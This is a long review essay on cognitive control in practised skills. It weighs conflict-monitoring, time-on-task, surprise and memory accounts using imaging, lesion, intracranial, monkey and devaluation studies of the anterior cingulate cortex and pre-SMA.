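Something has to prompt deliberate control to return to a skill, or to shift to another part of it. If the prompt is response conflict, the anterior cingulate cortex should be active on difficult trials that end correctly as well as on errors, and people should adjust on the next trial. If it is an outcome worse than expected, a correct response should change nothing, however hard it was to reach. If it is surprise, people should react to any rare outcome, even a success. If slower processing returns without a monitor to trigger it, extra brain activity on hard trials should reflect only the time they take, and much of the apparent adjustment should be memory for particular items.

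The other two views are harder to test here. Norman and Shallice never specified what activates their supervisory system, so any of these signals is consistent with their account. People who think control is always present don't need a trigger for its return, but they still have to explain what makes it change its target.

### Conflict or time on task

In 1998, the group that later published the conflict model scanned 13 people as letters appeared in pairs. The participants pressed one key for an X that followed an A and a second key for anything else. Because 70 per cent of trials were an A followed by an X, people were ready to press the first key after any A and inclined to press it whenever they saw an X. This created competition between the two responses when an A came before some other letter, or when an X came after one. Pairs with neither letter were as rare as each kind of competing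 pair but created no competition.

ACC activity rose both when people made mistakes and when they answered the competing pairs correctly. Of the 39 small blocks of tissue tested in the ACC, 10 responded to both errors and competition. This is evidence against the idea that the ACC only detects errors, since the correct trials contained none. It is weaker evidence against the idea that the ACC responds to surprise. People who had just seen an A had good reason to expect an X, so half of the competing pairs also broke that expectation.

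The conflict model also requires this activity to have effects. In *Anterior Cingulate Conflict Monitoring and Adjustments in Control*, Kerns, Cohen and colleagues tested for these effects in the Stroop task, controlling for repeated stimuli. Conflict-related activity in the ACC predicted both greater prefrontal activity and adjustments in behaviour. This matches the model's sequence, in which the ACC signals a need for control and the prefrontal cortex supplies it. But this is a correlation, and a general rise in effort or alertness could produce all three changes.

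Grinband, Savitsky and colleagues (2010), in *The Dorsal Medial Frontal Cortex is Sensitive to Time on Task*, argue that the region tracks how long a person works on a trial rather than conflict, and that conflict trials take longer. *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* describes how they tested this by choosing which trials to compare. The difference in ACC activity between conflict and non-conflict trials disappeared when the two were equally long, and reversed when the conflict trials were shorter.

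In *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, Weissman and Carp (2013) scanned 24 adults during a conflict task and during a simple task with only one possible response. Activity in the posterior medial frontal cortex rose with response time in the simple task too, and the increase was large enough to account for the whole difference between conflict and non-conflict trials in the conflict task.

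Supporters of the conflict model replied in *Errors of interpretation and modeling* (2011) that a trial with a conflicting word doesn't always produce more conflict than a trial with a matching one. Someone concentrating on the ink may answer a conflicting word quickly, with little competition from reading, and may hesitate over a matching word after a lapse of attention. The fast conflict trials are therefore those with the least conflict, so the model predicts what Grinband and colleagues found. The supporters add that "time on task" doesn't name a psychological process that would link a slow response to brain activity.

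The point about selection seems right, but if a slow response is better evidence of conflict than the stimulus is, conflict becomes hard to distinguish from anything else that slows people down. The defence is also harder to apply to Weissman and Carp's simple task, which had no alternative response to cause conflict.

*A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects* suggests that the two camps may be describing neighbouring regions, which would partly resolve their disagreement. It analysed data from 35 people who did the Stroop and Simon tasks. Responses took 641 milliseconds on average without conflict and 728 with it. After the researchers selected trials so that both averages were about 674, ACC activity no longer differed at its peak. Pre-SMA activity still differed, even when they compared fast trials with fast and slow with slow. *Brain Activations Related to Saccadic Response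 Conflict* had already reported, in an eye-movement task, conflict activity that response time couldn't explain.

The pre-SMA is therefore a better candidate for a conflict signal than the ACC, although the evidence is not conclusive. In the 35-person study, the researchers could not separate its activity from that of regions on the outer side of the frontal lobes, so the shared signal could come from resolving conflict rather than detecting it. Not every analysis ruled out the ACC, either. A regression that allowed for response time still found a small conflict effect there, 0.05 standard deviations compared with 0.13 in the pre-SMA. But the researchers measured each region's effect when it was largest, which makes finding one more likely.

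Neither conflict nor surprise easily explains another result from the same experiment. In some blocks half the trials involved conflict, and in others only a fifth did. Conflict delayed people by about 101 milliseconds when it was rare, compared with 65 when it was common. The conflict model predicts that the ACC should also have responded more strongly to rare conflict, because people had relaxed their control. A surprise account predicts the same, because the conflict was less expected. Instead, the ACC's conflict effect fell from 0.09 standard deviations when conflict was common to about 0.01 when it was rare. The researchers suggest that the ACC was anticipating the next stimulus from what people had learned about the block, so its activity may partly reflect preparation for a trial rather than a reaction to it.

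### The dispute over conflict adaptation

Interference is usually smaller just after a conflict trial. In the experiment with 35 people, it was about 91 milliseconds after a trial without conflict and 75 after one with conflict. Researchers call this the congruency sequence effect, and under the conflict model it results from narrowed attention. *Conflict adaptation effects in the absence of executive control* (2003) argued that the evidence should be re-evaluated. According to Schmidt (2018), in *Evidence against conflict monitoring and adaptation*, the paper's main objection is that people respond faster when exactly the same stimulus appears twice in a row.

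A hypothetical example shows how exact repetitions can look like a change in attention. Suppose a flanker task uses only the letters H and S. People respond in 600 milliseconds when the letters match and 700 when they conflict, but 60 milliseconds faster when a display exactly repeats the previous one. Exact repetitions can occur only when two consecutive displays are of the same type, matching or conflicting. If half of such pairs are exact repetitions, the average response times are as follows.

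| Previous display | Matching display now (ms) | Conflicting display now (ms) | Interference (ms) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matching | 570 | 700 | 130 |
| Conflicting | 600 | 670 | 70 |

Interference falls by 60 milliseconds after a conflict trial, although attention has not changed at all.

Some studies that left out the exact repetitions to avoid this problem found no sequence effect, but Bugg (2008) points out that doing so creates a different problem when the task has only two letters. The only other conflicting display that can follow SSHSS is HHSHH, so the letter people just ignored becomes the target, and the old target becomes a distractor. Stadler and Hogan (1996) reported that such complete reversals slow people down. In the example, a reversal that slowed responses by 40 milliseconds would completely hide a real 40-millisecond gain from improved attention. A null result from a two-letter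 task is therefore weak evidence against adaptation.

Later designs control for both repetition and contingency learning, in which people learn that a particular distractor usually goes with a particular response. In *The Congruency Sequence Effect 3.0*, Duthoo, Abrahamse and colleagues (2014) applied these controls to two Stroop tasks and a flanker task, and the sequence effect could appear in all three. Schmidt and Weissman (2014), in *Congruency Sequence Effects without Feature Integration or Contingency Learning Confounds*, found robust effects in two experiments with a different task. Schmidt has argued for years that conflict monitoring is an illusion, which makes the result more persuasive. *Ten years Diffusion Model for Conflict (DMC) tasks*, a review, describes the effect as particularly reliable and notes that in the Simon task the usual interference can even reverse after a conflict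 trial.

So more than the memory of a repeated stimulus carries over from one trial to the next, but it is less clear whether conflict is the trigger. Schmidt and Weissman mention two other proposed triggers, expectation and negative feeling. A person who has just met a conflicting word may expect another one, or may concentrate because the last trial was unpleasant. *Even with time, conflict adaptation is not made of expectancies* accepts that people routinely adjust to what has just happened, but argues that they rarely reset control strategically after a single conflict trial, and only under very specific conditions.

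Schmidt has not softened his position much. In a 2018 review, he argues that the newer evidence for conflict monitoring either has demonstrated confounds or plausibly has them. His alternative is a working computer model that stores a memory of each trial and retrieves similar ones to predict the response, much as in Logan's theory. It can learn when a response is likely as well as which one. The model reproduces a range of supposed control effects without measuring conflict or adjusting attention. This shows that memory could be enough to produce those effects, but not that it does produce them. A model with so many kinds of learning may also be hard to prove wrong.

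### When some words conflict more often than others

A related finding, which Jacoby, Lindsay and Hessels reported in 2003, is better evidence for the memory explanation. If the words "yellow" and "green" usually appear in matching ink while "blue" and "red" usually don't, and all four are mixed at random, people show more interference from "yellow" and "green" than from "blue" and "red". They can't prepare by concentrating harder in advance, because half of all trials involve conflict and they can't tell which word is coming next.

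The original conflict model can't produce this effect, because it raises or lowers attention to every colour at once. Blais, Robidoux and colleagues confirmed this in *Item-Specific Adaptation and the Conflict-Monitoring Hypothesis* by running a version of the model on 1,000 randomised lists. Simulated interference was 164.2 processing cycles for words that usually matched their ink colour and 163.5 for words that usually didn't. When they changed the model so that conflict adjusted attention only to the ink colour that had just appeared, interference was 191.5 cycles for the usually matching words and 161.3 for the others, a difference in the same direction as the effect.

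Schmidt sees a logical difficulty in any account of this kind, because a person has to read a word before deciding to ignore it for being "red". He allows that attention might drift away from a word as its identity becomes clear, but he thinks that learning which response each word predicts is enough to explain the effect.

The two explanations can be separated because a word can predict the response well without matching its ink. Schmidt found a robust difference between items that conflicted equally often but differed in how well the word predicted the response, but none between items that were equally predictive but conflicted at different rates. Hazeltine and Mordkoff reached a similar conclusion in 2014 with a different design. In an fMRI study, Grandjean and colleagues also attributed a link between this effect and ACC activity to prediction, which suggests that some of the brain evidence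 for conflict has the same confound.

Bugg and Hutchison defend a more limited role for conflict, in line with Bugg's view of control as a last resort. They presented the usually conflicting words in many different inks, which made the words poor predictors of the answer, and reported signs of attentional control. Schmidt replies that some word-ink pairs were still more common than others. A conflicting pair might appear 12 times for one word and 4 times for another, and people respond more slowly to rarer pairs even when neither word helps predict the answer. His explanation seems better supported for this effect. Either way, the effect isn't a good example of deliberate control returning, because it depends on a fast, learned reaction to each word.

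### Errors and rare events

The clearest behavioural evidence that surprise is the signal is Notebaert and colleagues' finding that people slow down after rare correct responses and after rare, irrelevant sounds. A signal for bad outcomes can't explain either effect. Surprise also explains the two results more simply than conflict does, because the sounds didn't call for any response that could compete with another. A supporter of the conflict model could still explain the slowing after correct responses, since a correct answer in a very hard task probably involved a lot of conflict.

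Surprise and conflict are harder to tell apart in brain activity. In *A computational model of anterior cingulate function in speeded response tasks*, Jones, Cho and colleagues (2002) analysed scans of 14 people who responded to two categories of stimuli. In some conditions one category appeared on only 17 per cent of trials, and the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC) responded more to the rare category than the common one. When both were equally common, it responded equally to both. The difference appeared even when people made no mistakes, and it was about the same whether they chose between two keys or decided whether to press a single key.

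If the signal reflects surprise, it should be larger on rare trials. Jones and colleagues argue that conflict explains this too, because a frequent response becomes easier to repeat and then competes with the rare one. When they built this into the conflict model, simulated conflict was higher on rare trials in all the tasks. Withholding a press counts as a response here, so conflict can arise even with a single key. Their simulation is a reasonable defence of the conflict model, but it means that we can't use a larger signal on rare trials to decide between the theories.

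The conflict model also predicts slowing after a correct response that involved conflict, but there is little sign of this in the usual laboratory tasks. In the study of 35 people, responses to matching stimuli were only about 4 milliseconds slower after a conflict trial, which could easily be chance. Conflict may still make people more cautious over a longer period. In experiments where people switch between tasks, such as naming a colour and judging whether a letter is upper case, some stimuli are relevant to two tasks. When a block contains such stimuli, people respond more slowly even to stimuli relevant to only one task.

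In *Dissociating response conflict and error likelihood in anterior cingulate cortex*, Yeung and Nieuwenhuis describe another theory, in which the ACC receives warnings from elsewhere rather than generating them, and uses them to learn how likely an error is. If so, the ACC could be active on hard trials even if another region first detected the difficulty.

### Damage to the ACC and recordings from inside the brain

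If a region triggers control, damage to it should impair control. Cipolotti, Mole and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex*, studied 176 patients with a stroke or tumour on one side of the brain, 102 of them with frontal damage. The patients had two minutes to name the ink colours of up to 112 colour words, each printed in a colour that conflicted with its meaning. Scores depended on the left lateral frontal cortex but not on the anterior cingulate cortex (ACC). A model based only on left lateral damage predicted scores better than a model based on ACC damage or on both.

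Studies like this often have too few patients with damage to the inner surface of the brain, since strokes rarely affect it. Cipolotti and colleagues checked for this with a second task, in which patients listed words beginning with S. Performance on it depended on medial frontal regions, including the part of the ACC they were testing, so the group had enough medial damage for an effect to show. Earlier, smaller studies had conflicting results. In one, 16 patients with ACC damage did no worse on the Stroop task than 15 without it. In another, surgeons had deliberately cut part of the ACC on both sides in 15 patients, and those with larger cuts did worse.

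The result for the 176 patients is strong evidence that people can name the ink colour of conflicting words without an intact ACC. Cipolotti and colleagues think it also counts against the ACC having a role in adjusting control, because poor adjustment should have lowered the scores too. This second conclusion is less convincing because every word on the sheet conflicted with its ink, so a patient could raise control once, on hearing the instructions, and keep it there. A mixture of matching and conflicting words, scored one trial at a time, would better test whether ACC damage prevents adjustment.

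Cipolotti and colleagues also object that two actions conflict only in relation to a goal. A typist who ends the word "kilo" with an "l" is just as wrong as one who ends it with a "t", even though "l" is closer to the correct key. A useful conflict signal would therefore have to depend on the goal, which is the kind of information the controller is supposed to provide. The conflict model partly avoids this problem because its monitor doesn't determine which response is right, but the objection still applies to any claim that conflict alone guides control. Cipolotti and colleagues add that large language models can hold complex conversations without a separate controller or conflict detector. This suggests that the behaviour doesn't require either, though a brain could still use them.

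The evidence that the medial frontal cortex is necessary is stronger for errors. Modirrousta and Fellows (2008) conclude in *Dorsal medial prefrontal cortex plays a necessary role* that rapid error processing depends on this region. One patient with a rare lesion confined to the ACC had a smaller error negativity than healthy people and corrected fewer mistakes. A different voltage change, which appears during conflict on correct trials, was larger than normal, and the patient also performed worse when there was conflict. The researchers who tested the patient suggest that the intact lateral prefrontal cortex could still detect the conflict.

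This is hard to reconcile with the simplest version of the conflict theory, in which one monitor in the ACC handles both errors and conflict. Yeung et al. (2004) explain the error negativity as the conflict that peaks just after a mistake. If so, losing the monitor should also weaken the conflict signal on correct trials. The evidence comes from only one patient, and damage can change a scalp voltage indirectly. But the pattern fits Stuss and Alexander's suggestion that the supervisor is several processes that can fail separately.

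Electrodes inside the brain avoid some of the uncertainty about where a signal comes from. *Cascade of neural processing orchestrates cognitive control in human frontal cortex* reports recordings from 469 electrodes in the frontal lobes, 34 of them in the ACC. At one ACC site, activity was stronger for conflicting Stroop words than for matching ones, regardless of the particular word and colour. The difference lined up more closely in time with the person speaking than with the word appearing. A conflict between responses could produce that timing, but so could a process that continues until the person answers.

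Researchers recorded single neurons in the human medial frontal cortex during two tasks that involved three kinds of conflict. Groups of neurons carried information about conflict, errors and how much control was needed. Part of this code was the same in both tasks, and part was specific to each. The researchers found that some neurons signalled conflict after it had occurred, and that this helped update a running estimate of the need for control, as a Bayesian model had predicted. On this account, conflict is evidence that changes how much control the person expects to need, rather than a direct trigger for control. An error could be further evidence for the same estimate. That would help explain why experiments designed to find a single trigger have repeatedly supported different ones.

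### What would settle it

Most of these experiments study habits that are only minutes old. Participants in the 35-person study did 12 practice trials of each task before starting, and Jones and colleagues used runs of 150 trials. The Stroop task involves reading, a lifelong skill, but in many versions people press a key for the ink colour, and despite decades of saying the word "red", they have had almost no practice at pressing the key that stands for it.

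The difference matters because practice changes the signals. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices* reviews studies in which ACC activity fell, often rapidly, as people practised a conflict task, although conflict still affected their behaviour about as much as before. The ACC may be more important while someone is learning what to expect from a task than when an old skill meets an unexpected obstacle. *Conflict adaptation in a confound-minimized face-word Stroop task* explores how to run one of the better-controlled designs in a scanner. Such a study would help to show whether the brain evidence holds without the repetition and prediction effects, but not whether it applies to a skill practised for years.

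A better test would use skilled typists and vary conflict, rarity and time separately. Some words could require a change to a familiar sequence of letters, which creates conflict. Others could appear in faint print, which slows typing without suggesting a different key. Each kind could be common in one block and rare in another, and the researchers would measure how carefully the typist handled the next, ordinary word. If conflict triggers control, she should take more care after the altered words, even when they are common and take no longer than the faint ones. If surprise triggers it, she should take more care after whichever kind is rare. If time on task triggers it, any word that took long enough should have the same effect. Briefly disrupting the pre-SMA in some sessions and the ACC in others would show whether either region is needed for the adjustment.

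## Whether the control displaced by practice stays available

A signal that something is wrong helps only if the person has a better method to switch to. Suppose the commuter first learned her route by reading street signs and checking a map, before habit replaced that slower method. When she meets the barrier, the brain regions that were very active on those first drives may become active again. Her ability to find her way with signs and a map may still be intact, and she may be able to use it at once, without relearning it.

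These are three separate claims. The same regions could become active while she struggles with a skill she has mostly forgotten, because many demanding tasks recruit them. Her map reading could be intact and still come too late to stop the habitual turn. The old method remains available after practice only if it is both intact and ready to use. Brain scans mainly show whether the same regions become active, so most of the evidence about the method itself must come from behaviour.

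### A new list of words

The best-known evidence of reactivation comes from a task in which people think of and say a verb for each noun on a list, such as "hit" for "hammer". Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994), in *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, used PET to scan people as they did this task and as they simply repeated the nouns. The difference between the two scans is roughly the activity that choosing a verb adds to reading and speaking.

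At first, choosing a verb added activity in the ACC, the left prefrontal cortex, the left temporal lobe and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same nouns, activity in all these areas had fallen significantly. Activity in the sylvian-insular cortex, around the deep fold above the temporal lobe, had risen on both sides of the brain. The circuitry for choosing a verb had become indistinguishable from that for repeating a noun. A new list of nouns reversed these changes. Raichle and colleagues concluded that people have two distinct circuits for selecting a word and can switch between them after very little practice.

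Practice had changed the task, so the first circuit's return with the new list does not necessarily show that it had been held in reserve. At first, people thought about what each noun meant and picked one of many possible verbs. By the end of practice, they were giving stereotyped answers to about 90 per cent of the nouns, according to Kelly and Garavan in *Human Functional Neuroimaging of Brain Changes Associated with Practice*. They were now doing a memory task, recalling the verb they had given before, even though the instructions had stayed the same.

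The effect of practice may have been specific to the nouns practiced. A new noun has no remembered verb attached to it, so people have to choose one, as they would if they had never taken part in the experiment. Logan's race explains this without any signal, since the slow process wins when there are no memories to retrieve. If the effect was specific to those nouns, the returning activity shows that practice on one list didn't carry over to another, but not that the original process was still available for the old nouns. Fifteen minutes of practice was also unlikely to destroy the ability to choose a verb, which people use whenever they speak.

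A better test would keep the old nouns and ask for different verbs. Someone who had said "hit" for "hammer" several times would have to suppress that answer and find another, such as "build". If she did this as well as a beginner, her ability to choose a verb would have survived and could override the memorised answer on demand. If she could do it but took much longer, the ability would be intact but the practised answer would be interfering with it. A new list can't distinguish these possibilities because it has no practised answers to suppress.

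### Whether practice reduces control or replaces it

Kelly and Garavan distinguish two ways in which practice can change brain activity. In "redistribution", people go through the same mental steps but need less support from regions involved in attention and control. In "reorganisation", they do the task differently, and different regions become active. Kelly and Garavan put the verb task in the second group, along with learning to read mirror-reversed text. Beginners turn the reversed letters around in their minds. After more than two weeks of training, they recognise the words more directly, and activity shifts from a visual pathway for spatial relations to one for recognising objects.

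If practice only reduced the support for a process, restoring that support would make it more deliberate again. If practice replaced the process, the person would have to restart something she had stopped using. For example, a practised mirror reader might fail to recognise an unfamiliar word and would then need to go back to turning the letters around.

In a scan, a region that has dropped out of the task is hard to distinguish from one that is only doing less, because the activity of either may be too low to detect. Kelly and Garavan therefore want evidence about the mental steps as well as the brain activity. They also warn that PET and fMRI measure the activity of connections between neurons only indirectly, so these methods are unlikely to show which physical change practice has produced.

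Even the verb task fits both descriptions. *The effects of practice on the functional anatomy of task performance* (1998) reviews it together with a maze-tracing task and describes the early activity as "scaffolding". In this account, one set of brain regions helps a beginner cope with a new task, and another set later stores the associations or abilities needed for skilled performance. Low activity in the first set during skilled performance doesn't show whether the beginner's method is still available, because activity could be low whether the method was kept or lost.

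The scaffolding also differed between the two tasks. In the verb task, it included left frontal regions, the ACC and the right cerebellum. In the maze task, early performance relied more on right premotor and parietal regions and the left cerebellum. Based on similarities across many studies, Kelly and Garavan name the prefrontal cortex, the ACC and the posterior parietal cortex as the main scaffolding regions. But if part of the scaffolding is specific to each task, renewed activity in those three areas would be incomplete evidence that the beginner's method had returned.

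### Attending to an overlearned sequence

Researchers can avoid the problem of new items by keeping the practised task the same and asking people to think about it. In a 1997 PET study by Jueptner and colleagues, volunteers learned sequences of eight finger movements by trial and error. They practised one sequence before the scan until they could perform it automatically. They were then scanned while performing it automatically, while performing it and thinking about each next movement, while learning a new sequence, and in a baseline condition.

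The dorsal prefrontal cortex and part of the ACC were active while people learned a new sequence but not while they performed a practiced one automatically. When people thought about the next movement in the practiced sequence, activity returned in the left dorsal prefrontal cortex and the right ACC. This is better evidence of reactivation than results from a new word list, because the movements stayed the same and only attention changed. Kelly and Garavan cite this finding as an example of attention regions becoming active again during an overlearned task.

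Both areas were less active when people attended to the old sequence than when they learned a new one. That makes sense, because a learner has to generate possible moves, check the outcomes and remember which ones worked, while someone who already knows the sequence only has to think ahead. So attending to the old sequence probably did not bring back the whole process people had used to learn it.

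It's also unclear how much the returning thoughts guided the fingers, since a person can silently rehearse a sequence while the movements continue by habit. To show that deliberate control had taken over, the experimenters would need to change the required sequence partway through and see whether attentive performers changed their movements sooner than inattentive ones. The study shows that people can direct attention to an automatic skill when asked, but it provides less evidence about whether that attention could repair or replace the skill if it failed.

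Other experiments make it harder to infer control from activity in the same regions. Kelly and Garavan describe studies in which people responded to a series of positions or colours that followed a hidden repeating sequence. People could become faster without noticing the sequence. When they did notice it, activity increased in frontal and parietal areas. This increase accompanied new knowledge while people were getting better at the task, so it isn't always a sign that a routine has broken down.

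Brain activity can also change while performance stays the same. In a study by Shadmehr and Holcomb, people learned to reach accurately while a robotic arm pushed against their movements. Activity shifted from frontal areas toward the parietal cortex and cerebellum, but the shift appeared only in a test five and a half hours after practice ended, and performance hadn't improved further by then. If frontal activity can fall without a change in performance, a rise isn't enough to show that a different process now controls the movement.

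### Reversing a practised rule

Reversing a rule is a harder test of whether control can return, because the old response is still available and is now wrong. Botvinick and colleagues describe a 1993 PET study in which Paus and colleagues reversed rules for three kinds of response. In one version, people practised moving their eyes in a particular direction for each of three simple visual stimuli, and the researchers then changed which direction went with which stimulus. In the other versions, people pressed buttons in response to visual stimuli or said one word in response to another.

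In the eye, hand and speech versions alike, the ACC was more active after the change than during the overlearned task, which suggests that its involvement doesn't depend on a particular kind of movement. Unfamiliar items can't explain the difference, because the stimuli and responses were familiar and only their pairings were new.

But people also had to learn the new pairings, so the extra ACC activity could come from that learning, from the clash with the old response or from taking longer to answer. The comparison was with overlearned performance, not with people's first attempts at the original pairings, so it shows that activity increased but not that the brain returned to its state at the start of learning.

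In a related experiment, Taylor and colleagues (1994) tested a much older habit, naming letters. They showed people the letters B, J, Q and Y one at a time. In one condition, people named each letter. In another, they followed a simple rule to say a different letter from the set, such as "Y" when they saw J. The ACC was again more active when people had to override the usual response. Most adults have been naming letters since childhood, so the increase isn't limited to habits acquired during an experiment. However, people were applying a new rule rather than returning to a method they had used before letter naming became automatic.

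When Shiffrin and Schneider reversed their letter search task, participants said they had gone back to rehearsing the letters, but they took more than twice as long to recover as they had taken to learn the original task. So a person may resume a deliberate method and still need a long time to learn to use it against the habit.

### Monkeys that switch in response to a cue

The monkeys that had to look at the coloured target matching a central cue provide better evidence about the moments before a habitual response. On each trial, a pink and a yellow target appeared shortly before the cue took on its colour, so after repeated pink trials a monkey could prepare to look at the pink target before it knew which colour to choose. When the cue then turned yellow, the monkey responded more slowly and made more mistakes. It tended to look at the previously correct colour, especially if its eyes moved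 before what Hikosaka and Isoda call the "behavioural differentiation time", the point after which it could choose the new colour.

Pre-SMA neurons became active before the behavioural differentiation time on successful switches, but too late on failed ones. They weren't active on trials that repeated the previous colour.

Switching also requires stopping the old response and promoting the new one. A second task, in which the monkey sometimes had to withhold its movement, showed how the neurons contributed. Some suppressed the habitual eye movement, some helped the alternative, and others did both. The suppressing neurons tended to become active first. This order makes sense because a habit is faster than a controlled response, so stopping the habit gives the alternative time to develop.

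Hikosaka and Isoda suggest that these signals pass through the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain whose outputs inhibit movement. One part, the subthalamic nucleus, could increase that inhibition and stop the habitual eye movement. Another, the caudate nucleus, could then release the new movement from inhibition. This would explain how a cortical area could replace one action with another without directing every muscle. The pre-SMA recordings alone don't establish each connection in this proposed circuit.

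Stimulating the pre-SMA before the behavioural differentiation time raised the success rate, which is the strongest evidence that the alternative response was available. A brief electrical pulse couldn't have taught the monkeys to look at the yellow target after a yellow cue, so they must already have known to do this, and the stimulation helped them use that knowledge in time. This supports the claim that a response can survive intact and take over without relearning, even on trials when habit would otherwise have determined the movement.

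However, the monkeys had practised looking at both colours and might have used the other rule only a few trials earlier, so the alternative wasn't a slow, general method that practice had displaced. Similarly, if the commuter regularly drove two routes to work and found the first closed, her difficulty would be changing to the second in time. We can infer much less from the experiment about a driver who has used one route for years and must go back to reading a map.

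### Monkeys that switch after a smaller reward

A monkey can also learn from the result of an action that it should do something else. In another experiment that Hikosaka and Isoda describe, monkeys received a reward for either pushing or turning a handle. The correct movement stayed the same for a variable number of trials, and then its reward shrank by 30 per cent with each further correct trial. The monkey was free to switch to the other movement, and when it did, the full reward returned.

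Here, the important activity was in the ACC. A typical neuron became more active between the smaller reward and the monkey's switch to the other movement. It was much less active after a full reward, and it stayed inactive when the reward became smaller but the monkey kept making the same movement. If the neuron had responded only to the disappointing reward, it should have been active whether or not the monkey switched. Its activity was more closely related to switching movements in response to the smaller reward.

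When the researchers chemically inactivated the ACC, the monkeys became worse at switching in response to a smaller reward, which is causal evidence that the region contributes to this kind of switch. This is compatible with the finding that people with ACC damage can still name the ink colours of conflicting words. Those people knew from the instructions which response to make, while the monkeys had to decide from a declining reward when to change.

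Once again, both movements were familiar, so a monkey that stopped pushing could turn the handle without having to work out a new action. The experiment therefore shows how a poor outcome can prompt a switch to a known alternative, but it doesn't test what happens when every familiar response has failed.

The monkey experiments separate two ways deliberate control might fail to return. If the driver sees the warning sign but her hands turn before she can stop them, she needs to suppress the habit faster. If she reaches the barrier and keeps trying the same road, she needs to connect the poor result with a change of action. In both cases she might know a good alternative, so a failure to switch is weak evidence that practice has erased that alternative.

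### When the pre-SMA is damaged or disrupted

Damage confined to the pre-SMA is very rare in people. In *A dissociation between stopping and switching actions*, Roberts and Husain (2015) tested KP, a 28-year-old woman who'd had a small blood-vessel abnormality surgically removed from her right pre-SMA, and compared her with ten healthy volunteers. Her damage didn't extend into the ACC.

In the main task, she saw a green arrow and pressed the left or right key to match its direction. In a stopping version, a red bar followed on half of the trials, and she had to withhold the press. In a switching version, a red arrow pointing the other way meant she had to press the other key instead. The computer adjusted the delay before the red signal until she succeeded about half the time.

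This lets researchers estimate how long it takes to change a response. Suppose someone usually presses a key 400 milliseconds after the green arrow appears, and manages to change the response half the time when the red arrow follows 150 milliseconds after the green one. Changing the response then takes roughly 250 milliseconds. A longer estimate means the person needs earlier warning.

| Measure | KP (ms) | Healthy volunteers (ms) |
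|---|---:|---:|
| Time needed to stop | 150 | 177 |
| Time needed to switch, 4 weeks after surgery | 382 | 268 |
| Time needed to switch, 10 weeks after surgery | 329 | 268 |
| Time needed to switch, 15 weeks after surgery | 324 | 268 |

KP could stop normally but was significantly slower than the volunteers to switch in all three sessions. General slowness doesn't easily explain this, because her ordinary responses to the green arrow weren't reliably slower than theirs. In a flanker task, she responded more slowly to every kind of display, but conflicting arrows delayed her by a normal amount in proportion to her overall speed.

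This fits the monkey results, since it suggests that the pre-SMA helps to replace one action with another in time. It also shows that a person can have an alternative available but be slow to use it. KP understood the red arrow and could press the other key, but she needed an extra tenth of a second to make the change. A delay that long could make a driver approaching a junction miss a detour.

Obeso, Robles and colleagues (2013), in *Dissociating the Role of the pre-SMA in Response Inhibition and Switching*, found almost the opposite pattern. They applied brief magnetic pulses, which can temporarily disrupt a brain region, to the right pre-SMA of healthy volunteers and analysed data from 14 people. The pulses increased the time needed to stop from about 253 to 282 milliseconds, while comparison pulses at the top of the head had no such effect. The pulses made almost no difference to the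 extra time people took on switch trials compared with ordinary trials, which was about 28 milliseconds without a pulse and 31 with one.

Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. KP had to press a key that was the correct answer to many other arrows, so the two responses competed throughout the task. In the experiment with magnetic pulses, the switch response was always a thumb press on the space bar. People could keep that response ready, so they might not have needed to replace one action plan with another as KP had to.

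The methods also have different weaknesses. A magnetic pulse can affect connected regions, as Roberts and Husain point out, while a patient's brain may have adjusted in the weeks since surgery. KP is a single patient, and her ten comparison volunteers were mostly men. Earlier experiments add some support for the pre-SMA having a role in switching. In one cited by Hikosaka and Isoda, repeated magnetic stimulation of the area disrupted performance on switch trials but not on others. On balance, the evidence favours some role in switching, although the size of that role may depend on how strongly the responses compete.

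Roberts and Husain also mention an experiment in which researchers temporarily inactivated the pre-SMA on one side of monkeys' brains. The animals became worse at learning new sequences but could still perform sequences they knew well. So a region that helps with new learning can be unnecessary for a practised routine, as we would expect if routine performance leaves some control unused. But further evidence would be needed to show that an old method remains intact there.

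### Testing whether an action still depends on its goal

A practised action can look the same whether a person performs it by habit or because she still wants the result. Researchers use a devaluation test to tell the difference. First, an animal learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then makes the food less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat until it is full. Finally, the animal can press the lever again, but pressing no longer delivers food.

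If the animal now presses much less, its behaviour depends on how much it values the food. If it presses as often as before, the lever seems to trigger the action regardless of the result. Experimenters must withhold the food in the final stage, because otherwise the animal could press by habit, taste food it no longer wanted and learn from that to stop. The test is meant to show whether the animal can use what it already knows about the lever and the current value of the food.

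In *Prefrontal modulation of striatal engagement*, Koszeghy and Passecker (2026) write that the main signs of goal-directed behaviour include sensitivity to the value of an outcome and the ability to put together new sequences of actions to reach a desired result. In their view, both depend on an internal model of how actions lead to outcomes. A driver with such a model would avoid the closed street and could combine familiar streets into a route she had never driven.

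The test is less informative about whether displaced knowledge survives. An animal that keeps pressing the lever may have lost the connection between pressing and food, or it may still know the connection but not use it because the habit is stronger. Its behaviour would be the same in either case. The commuter who drives past the turning to the pharmacy still knows where the pharmacy is, but someone watching only her driving might think she had forgotten.

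A devaluation test can also give a positive result when slow, deliberate control isn't guiding each step. Koszeghy and Passecker discuss "goal-dependent habits", in which having a goal automatically triggers an action. For instance, wanting coffee might send someone straight to the kitchen without deliberation. If they stop wanting coffee, the trigger disappears and so does the habit, which makes their behaviour sensitive to the value of coffee. The test therefore measures dependence on a goal, which is only part of deliberate control as the term is used here.

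Their theory also describes two ways to change a habitual action. Direct signals from the prefrontal cortex to the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, can switch between strategies that an animal has already learned. This takes milliseconds to seconds and doesn't require connections between neurons to change. In the slower process, dopamine adjusts those connections over minutes to hours, so that the animal learns new associations or revises old ones.

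We can use this distinction to tell whether control stayed available or has to develop again. If a person can use the alternative on the first trial after a cue, relearning is an unlikely explanation. If performance improves only gradually over many trials, the improvement probably involves some new learning. The monkeys that changed colour rules in response to a cue belong in the first group, while Shiffrin and Schneider's participants fit the second much better.

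The two routes can still contribute to the same recovery. A driver might immediately abandon her usual road and start looking at street signs, then gradually get better at finding a route that way. The immediate switch would show that she could resume a deliberate strategy, and the gradual improvement would show that the strategy needed practice. Koszeghy and Passecker propose this division as a theoretical framework based on evidence from rodents and primates. It describes how a reserve could work but does not prove that every skill has one.

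### What each result supports

The experiments differ so much in what people or animals had to recover that a single answer for all of them would be misleading.

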